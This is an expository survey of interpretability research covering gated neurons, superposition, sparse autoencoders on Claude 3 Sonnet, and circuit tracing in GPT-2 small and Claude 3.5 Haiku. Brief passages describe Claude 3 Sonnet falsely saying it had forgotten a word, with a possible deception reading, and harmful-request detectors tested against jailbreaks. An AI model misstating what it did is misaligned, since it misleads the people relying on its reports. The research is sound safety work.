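Modern language models complicate the counting, because each neuron can have two opposite kinds of output. Many models use gated neurons, which compute

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\times(u\cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the token's residual stream, $g$ and $u$ are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. The first factor works as a gate. If $g\cdot x=3$ and $u\cdot x=-2$, the activation is −5.7, and if $g\cdot x$ drops to −3, the gate nearly closes and the activation is only 0.28. Strong activations can therefore be positive or negative, and researchers call the two sides the neuron's poles.

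In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He contrasts this with two results from 2023. In an Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

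The rise from 1.7% to 90% exaggerates the change, because the models, the tools and the standard of success all differ. Cammarata acknowledges that his figure depends on thresholds. A neuron that fires strongly for Donald Trump fires weakly for MAGA hats and for people around Trump, so the threshold determines whether it counts as responding to one thing or several. Tools can also make a neuron seem polysemantic when it isn't. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to respond to unrelated things because the tool covered only the preceding text, until someone noticed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next.

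Researchers have not settled on what counts as one job for a neuron. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from a 2026 machine learning conference, identifies several criteria in the literature. A neuron might fire on a coherent set of inputs, have a short description, or play one causal role in the model's computation, and it can meet one criterion but not another. The paper argues that a unit has a single meaning only if it corresponds to one causally relevant variable and splitting it further would not improve the explanation. An audit that mainly checks whether a neuron's triggers make sense to a person falls short of showing this.

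In the public argument, people have also treated three different claims as one: that most neurons have short, accurate descriptions, that superposition is absent, and, most ambitiously, that people now understand, or nearly understand, whole models.

### Testing the descriptions

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence to the essay's case for neurons. It tests how few neurons a model needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in choosing "like" rather than "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". The researchers left a small set of neurons unchanged in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B and fixed the rest at their average activations. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of its preference for the correct verb, and fixing those 200 instead removed almost all of it.

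Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than the features that sparse autoencoders find. Arora and colleagues attribute part of this gap to measuring the MLP layer's output, after a matrix has mixed the neurons' activations together. The entries of that output have no special status, for the same reason that single entries of the residual stream have none. Measuring the neurons before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap.

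Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, however. The broadest test so far comes from Goodfire itself. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, uses only a few selected experts for each token. For every token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from the most extreme 3% of its activations at either end.

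They then traced which earlier parts of the model caused each strong activation and which later parts used it, and sorted these small circuits into groups they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others, though they concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Sorting by what a neuron does in the computation is a clear improvement on asking whether its triggers look alike, because it comes closer to the single causal role that a strict definition requires.

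AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways. In the detection test, another model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text, which is a fairly easy test. Someone who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can tell a passage about Denver from a random one, but may still wrongly predict whether the neuron fires in a passage about Utah.

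In the harder task of simulation, the researchers switched off a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then replaced its activations with ones that a model had guessed, token by token, from the description alone. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the repairable damage, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture much, though not all, of what the neurons contribute. The descriptions also helped produce new text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

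These tests mostly concern what makes a neuron fire. The structure of a transformer helps in studying the neuron's output. Every time a neuron fires, it adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so only the size and sign can change. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined these outputs with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates such lists into words.

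One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its triggers, it is as odd as the cat-and-car neuron. An automated description of when it fires did not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons wrote two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

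All these results depend on the texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) argues that the point of inspecting a model is to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so a good explanation must work on unusual inputs. The blogger suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards), "glitch tokens" that trigger strange behaviour, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt.

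The objection is serious because averages hide rare failures. Suppose a kind of text makes up one token in a thousand, and switching off the weak activations doubles the model's loss on it. If that text was otherwise as easy to predict as the rest, the average loss would rise by only 0.1%, well below the 2.9% that Tigges and colleagues found. The activations they removed could therefore be unimportant for ordinary text but essential for the inputs that worry safety researchers. The evidence that most neurons have useful short descriptions is solid for strong activations on ordinary text, but there is not yet much evidence beyond that.

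### What remains of superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is only one possible explanation for it, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose one neuron's activation is A + B and another's is A − B, where A and B are features. Both neurons are polysemantic because they respond to both features. But adding the activations gives 2A and subtracting them gives 2B, so each feature can be recovered without interference from the other. The features are not in superposition, since there are as many neurons as features and no interference between them.

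Finding neurons with clear functions does not rule out superposition, which can occur elsewhere in the model. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries for each token, and the model must use them to predict which of about 128,000 possible tokens comes next. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another in a space of that size, so many of the directions in the stream must overlap.

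Cammarata's smaller versions of InceptionV1 are evidence about how networks cope with a shortage of neurons, but they do not contradict the mathematics. The basic toy model has features that are unrelated to one another, so it cannot save space by merging similar ones. Photographs do contain similar features, such as sports cars and estate cars, and a neuron that covers both loses little. A network may merge similar features for as long as it can, and combine unrelated ones only when no similar ones are left. It is not known how often large language models reach that point.

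Some evidence favours directions that run across many neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, another early image-recognition network, with the network's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand. Cammarata could reply that old architectures produce messy neurons, as the original InceptionV1 did. That would explain why AlexNet's neurons are hard to read, but it would also mean that clean neurons depend on the architecture and that the next design could lose them.

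Shone and Dunlap also found that altering a few neurons is seldom enough to make a model misstate a fact. Most of the neurons that matter represent things related to the fact, so a person can still interpret them, but the model's knowledge of the fact lies in their combination. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata himself accepts that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The evidence has weakened the old argument that superposition makes neurons impossible to interpret, but it has not shown that superposition is absent.

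### How much of a model is that?

Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and asked how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it had to keep went up about twentyfold. The same happened in every family of dense models, which are models that run all their neurons on every token:

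| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share suggests that larger models are more specialised, but the number of neurons used matters more to a person trying to follow a computation. Someone who read one neuron's description every second would need more than three days to read about the 286,000 that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for one token. If 3% of those neurons had no known function, as in Cammarata's audit of a different model, about 8,600 would remain unexplained.

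inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure looks less impressive under a wider count. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested has one expert that runs on every token, and they left it untouched. With its neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12%.

Neurons in experts may also seem more selective than they are. A part of the model called the router assigns tokens to experts, so a neuron might seem to respond only to legal terms, for example, because its expert rarely receives anything else. In two other models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from how the tokens were grouped. inneratom-ai has not yet tested this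 on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the result may not apply there.

The best-known critics of the essay mostly object to its wider message. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor*. The studies by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap, which came out weeks later, are a fairly good answer to the charge that it is a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose team explained the modular addition network, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

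Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models. He thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. It is unclear what the 0.01% is a percentage of, but it and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because a description of a neuron is a small part of an explanation.

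The modular addition network shows how little descriptions of individual neurons explain. About 85% of its neurons respond mostly to a single frequency, so each of those can be described briefly. Someone with a complete list of these descriptions would still not know that the network adds angles, or how its neurons jointly approximate an integral. Researchers took more than another year to work out the integral. That network only does modular addition, whereas a language model does a vast number of different things with neurons that its layers combine in different ways for every token, and nobody can explain the whole. Cammarata himself told MIT Technology Review that his news is not a full solution.

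Partial understanding can still be useful, and readable neurons are practical because they come with the model and need no second network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons by what makes them fire and what they write, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

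## Extracting features from Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) is the best-known attempt to undo superposition. It applied a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic was selling at the time.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes one activation vector $x$ from the model, such as a token's residual stream at some layer, and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry $i$ has a direction $d_i$ in the same space as $x$. The encoder first computes how active each entry is, with the same arithmetic as a ReLU neuron:

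$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

The decoder then multiplies each direction by its entry's activation and adds up the results, together with a constant vector $c$:

$$\hat{x}=c+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder weights $e_i$, the biases $b_i$, the directions and the constant to minimise a loss, averaged over many activation vectors:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\Big]$$

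The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise avoid it by making the activations tiny and the directions long. The loss doesn't measure meaning, so people have to work out afterwards what, if anything, the entries stand for.

Suppose that activation vectors had only two numbers, and that an SAE had three entries, labelled by the texts that activate them. With $c=0$ and $x=(3,4)$, the encoder computes the following:

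| Entry | Direction | Encoder weights | Bias | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Bridges | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | −0.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.5, 1.5) | −6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6), which has a squared error of 0.25. At $\lambda=1$ the loss is 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75. The SAE could also have represented the vector as San Francisco plus bridges. The best activations for those two entries are 2.5 and 3.5, which would give a loss of 0.5 + 6 = 6.5. This is higher mainly because the two activations add up to more than the single activation of 4.5.

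At $\lambda=0$, both descriptions could reconstruct the vector perfectly, so the loss would not favour either. At $\lambda=4$, the best activation for the Golden Gate entry drops to 3 and the squared error rises to 4. At $\lambda=10$, no entry is active. A higher $\lambda$ therefore leaves fewer active entries to read, but they account for less of what was in the model. Even at $\lambda=1$, the activation is 4.5 instead of the exact 5, a bias known as shrinkage.

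The loss also doesn't depend on how the model uses the vector. If later layers use San Francisco and bridges separately, the SAE's shorter description is wrong.

### What Anthropic found

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. They counted an entry as unused if it stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens.

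| Entries in dictionary | Unused | Left in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

In all three, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

To label an entry, the researchers read the texts that activated it most strongly. For a few entries with simple labels, they also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the label fit about 1,000 activating examples, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (an exact fit). The texts that most strongly activated the Golden Gate Bridge entry nearly all referred to the bridge. Those that activated it more weakly included references to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. The entry also responded to mentions of the bridge in Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs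 of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

These grades show that the bridge is usually present when the entry is active, but not that the entry is active whenever the bridge is present, which the researchers found harder to measure.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" also tested how changing a feature's activation affects the model's output. When the Golden Gate Bridge feature was fixed at ten times its highest normal activation, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another feature responded to a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Forcing this feature on made the model report an error in correct code. When the code was faulty, forcing the feature far below zero made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the fault.

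This is good evidence for the labels, because the researchers chose them from the texts that activate each entry and then correctly predicted what would happen in other texts. But the activations were far outside the normal range. Grindrod (2026) points out in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that such steering is artificial and often breaks the model. Steering shows what a direction can make the model do, which may differ from what the direction does in ordinary use.

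The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimated that an SAE would need around a billion working entries to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Finding every feature in every layer this way would probably take much more computing power than it took to train the model.

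### Splitting, absorption and the remainder

A larger dictionary can add missing concepts, but it can also split a smaller dictionary's features into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. The smallest of Anthropic's dictionaries had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate features for tokens starting with a capital L and a small l, which are still easy to recognise and may even be useful. But because of splitting, the number of features found depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

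Absorption is more dangerous because it leaves gaps that are hard to notice. In an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found an entry that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word. A more specific entry for "short" activated instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. That component was about a fifth as large as in the main entry, but the "short" entry was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

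Switching off the "short" entry sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the entry's direction. The "short" entry therefore contained the information that the word starts with S.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so one entry that represents both the word and its first letter incurs a smaller penalty than two separate entries. Likewise, in the three-entry example, the San Francisco entry does not activate on a vector that contains its direction. In a toy dataset, absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another, and it disappeared when the features were independent. Chanin and colleagues found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not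 remove it. An entry labelled "deception" could therefore fail to activate on a particular kind of deception that has its own entry.

Anthropic's SAEs also left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Shrinkage and missing rare features both contribute to this. Templeton and colleagues also suspect that models spread some features over several layers, in which case an SAE trained on a middle layer captures only the part that earlier layers have written. Like an average loss, the share of variance can understate how much rare features matter.

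### Features that are not single directions

An SAE entry has one direction, but some features need more. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation or shift of the space separates it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude could fail this test because they can vary independently. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE entries with similar directions and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic, much as the modular addition network used its circles for numbers.

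Two coordinates describe any point on a circle exactly. But if the SAE can use only one entry at a time, it needs 63 entries spaced evenly round the circle to keep the error below 5% of the radius. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of entries. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that this growth is steeper for features with more dimensions. It also proves that the sparsity penalty favors extra directions even when the existing ones can already reconstruct the feature. In the three-entry example, the San Francisco and bridge directions already cover the whole space, but adding the diagonal one lowers the loss from 6.5 to 4.75.

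The model may not use the whole circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the spaces between the weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B. If the circle represented continuous time, late Monday should lie noticeably closer to Tuesday. But clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. Pushing the activation along the circle towards the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train.

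Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days of the week behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. If so, seven separate entries would describe the days better than the circular picture suggests, but they would leave out the order of the days, which the model needs for calendar arithmetic.

### Plausible features in random networks

An SAE can produce convincing features even from a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models, a family of open language models, and on copies with random parameters. A language model described each sampled entry, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were those where the entry was active.

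On the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, descriptions of entries from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained model. In the smallest models, the random copies scored noticeably worse than the trained ones. When the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual starting vector, scores fell to near chance, so high scores were not automatic.

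The likely reason is that text is already sparse. Any given word is absent from most sentences, and a random network can pass that pattern on to the SAE. Entries from the random copies tended to respond to one token or a handful, which makes them easy to describe. A high average score for descriptions is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. But in trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, so Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing real in those models.

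*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test that randomises the SAE instead of the model. It compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which either the directions or the encoder weights stayed at or near their random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. One version let each direction move up to 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves room for considerable learning, so its scores are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem. Still, a good score on a benchmark that hardly separates these versions from ordinary SAEs does not establish that an SAE has found the model's own features.

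Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four leading types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, close to the figure Anthropic reported for Claude 3 Sonnet. Three of the types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. The artificial data may differ from real activations in many ways, but the result shows that an SAE can explain that much of the variance and still miss most of the features.

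### DeepMind's comparison with simple probes

If SAEs find the concepts that a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B. They compared SAE entries with a linear probe on the whole residual stream.

The researchers expected the SAEs to do best on unfamiliar data, because a detector built from a few meaningful entries should have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns than a probe that can use everything. They trained the detectors on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test set also had different jailbreaks and different harmless requests that looked harmful. For example, some harmless requests in the training set asked how many words a dangerous-looking text contained, while some in the test set asked the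 model to repeat such a text in capitals.

Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe was almost perfect, scoring 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Detectors built on a single SAE entry could not fit even the training data. Those built on a moderate number of entries, up to about 20, came close to the probe on familiar data but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

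Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction left out information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar data. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the original activations scored only 0.002 lower on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. There it ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the original probe.

One task is not enough to judge how useful SAEs are. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, and if so, even a perfect SAE would have no small set of entries for it. Smith and colleagues grant this, but argue that a tool that doesn't isolate a concept people need is the wrong tool for that job. They also cite other teams' disappointing results from using SAEs to probe models, steer them and remove knowledge from them. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and gave fundamental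 research on them a lower priority.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Kantamneni and Engels (2025) list three successes reported in earlier studies: removing bias from a classifier, finding unwanted features in a model of people's preferences, and stopping a model from writing a kind of code called regular expressions. They note that each study examined a single example, and that some compared SAEs with stronger alternatives than others did. In their own work, according to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong alternative.

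The better defence of SAEs is that a probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. DeepMind's own experiment supports this. An SAE entry for question marks was one of the best at separating the first version of the harmful and harmless requests. The team then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions, and corrected the data. The comparison was therefore slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe might also have learned to look for question marks without that correction. Kantamneni and his colleagues found similar flaws in other datasets without SAEs, by reading the texts that most activated an ordinary probe, but they still needed labels to train the probe.

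Templeton and colleagues give an example that needed no labels. They told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it answered that it had, although a transformer cannot forget a word that is still in its input. Among the features active just before the answer, they found one for inner conflicts and dilemmas, which they would not have thought to train a probe for. When they set it to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. The feature could have several uses, so its activation alone doesn't show that the model was in conflict or meant to deceive, but it gave the researchers something to test.

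This is a sensible role for a method with these faults, because someone searching for ideas can catch missing features and misleading labels with further experiments. The same faults mean that an inactive "deception" feature does not prove a model is honest.

### Repairs in 2026

Most newer variants change the dictionary's structure. Dalili and Mahdavi replace single directions with groups of directions, and limit how many groups can be active at once instead of penalizing every active entry. One group can then hold a whole circle. A separate penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need. In Mistral 7B, they selected 77 entries of an ordinary SAE that responded to the names of months, but only 8 groups of their version. The most important group contained the whole ring of months in calendar order. In GPT-2, their version had less absorption than an ordinary SAE and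 was better at predicting individual members of a family of concepts from a few numbers, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

*Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in a hierarchy instead, which addresses the condition that causes absorption. According to Smith and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, had already made substantial progress on absorption. But they were among the three types that recovered fewer than a tenth of the features in the artificial data. Fixing one known fault evidently doesn't guarantee a correct dictionary, and nobody has a list of a real model's features to check it against.

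### Do features have meanings of their own?

In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, a language model seems to build meanings out of parts. "King" might be a combination of features such as masculine, royal and leader, each with its own meaning. Grindrod considers whether this undermines holism, the view that words mean what they do partly because of their relations to other words. Language models had seemed to support holism because they represent a word by its distance from other words, rather than by its exact coordinates. Grindrod concludes that the holistic picture still holds, provided that features are countable.

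SAE failures give a more direct reason to doubt that entries have meanings in isolation. A "San Francisco" entry covers more when it is the only such entry in the dictionary than when it is one of eleven. The "starts with S" entry stands only for words that start with S and have no entry of their own that already represents their first letter. In the three-entry example, removing the Golden Gate Bridge entry and retraining would make the San Francisco entry respond to a vector on which it had been inactive.

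But these are facts about dictionaries, and training a new SAE doesn't change the model. Adding the Golden Gate Bridge direction to Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream has the same effect whatever other features a dictionary contains. The direction can therefore have a stable meaning within that model. That effect depends on how later layers respond to the direction, so the same list of numbers could do something else, or nothing, in another model.

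## Tracing individual answers inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary of features doesn't show which features led a model to a particular answer. Finding that out requires causal tests, such as ablation or activation patching. In March 2025 Anthropic combined such tests with a new kind of map to trace short answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model it had released five months earlier. The tests are easier to follow in a smaller model.

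### Finding the right name in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching to work out how it does so.

Activation patching compares two runs of the model. The clean run uses the sentence above, and the altered run uses the same sentence with three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. The researchers then repeat the clean run and replace one activation with its value from the altered run. If the answer gets worse, the original activation carried information the model used to produce its answer.

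To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues compared the scores of the two names. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name scored 3.56 higher on average, which makes it about 35 times as likely as the wrong one ($e^{3.56}\approx 35$). If patching one attention head lowered the difference to 1.56, the right name would be about five times as likely, and the head's measured effect would be 2.

A head can affect the answer directly or by influencing later heads. To separate these effects, the researchers mostly used path patching, which changes what a head passes to chosen later parts of the model without changing its other effects. They started at the output and worked backwards. Three late heads, which they call name movers, attend to a name and copy it to the output. Four earlier heads turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, and even earlier heads detect the repetition. The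 model therefore finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the other.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. When the researchers fixed the other heads at their average activations on sentences with random names, the circuit kept 87% of the score difference. They also used the circuit to find a way to mislead the model. If the model rules out repeated names, an extra sentence that mentions Mary again should make it choose the wrong name more often. With such a sentence, the model gave the wrong name the higher score 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an extra mention of John lowered the rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

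Switching off all three name movers lowered the score difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore poor evidence that a part is unused. The researchers also looked for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently. For the worst group they found, the two differed by 3.09, nearly as much as the original score difference. The circuit describes the model's normal operation well, but it is incomplete.

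### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Wang and colleagues could not test every group of heads, because 26 heads form 67 million groups. Searching for the smallest circuit from scratch would be far harder, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about $2\times10^{43}$ candidates.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding minimal circuits is computationally intractable in the worst case. Such proofs show that a method that was fast for every network could also quickly solve a large family of other problems, which nearly all computer scientists believe have no fast solution. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which is about finding circuits with provable guarantees, cites their work.

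The worst case may be a contrived network unlike anything training produces, so the proof doesn't rule out finding useful circuits in real models. But it means researchers usually have to rely on shortcuts, and someone who has found a small circuit cannot be sure there isn't a smaller one.

In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) describe a search they applied to models with up to 70 billion parameters. They prove that the number of steps it takes grows only a little faster than the square of the number of features. This does not contradict the earlier result, because they do not prove that the search finds the smallest circuit.

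### How to build an attribution graph

Attention heads are large parts that may do many jobs, so Anthropic wanted to trace answers through features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The first step is to replace the model's MLP layers with a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the same activations it reads, whereas a transcoder reads what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, so it imitates a step of computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones:

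$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets a number to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both prediction errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token on average.

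For a single prompt, the researchers then freeze attention by copying the real model's attention patterns and treating them as fixed. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the true MLP output. The resulting replacement model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

With attention frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is an edge of the graph:

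$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Suppose a "Texas" feature receives input from a "Dallas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5, a "state" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.2, and an error term that adds 0.4. The edges are 2, 0.6 and 0.4, so "Dallas" contributes two thirds of the total input of 3.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers estimate how much each feature influences the answer along all paths through the graph and remove those with little influence. This usually cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features and group related ones by hand. To test the graph, they suppress or activate a group in the real model and check whether the answer changes as predicted. They choose the groups and labels before seeing the results.

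### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer from similar sentences, or it could have worked out the state first.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". A direct connection also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

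In the best test, the researchers swapped one state for another. They found "California" features using a similar prompt about Oakland, then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features instead. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, the swap should not have produced California's capital. Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit the circuit less well.

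### How Haiku adds 36 and 59
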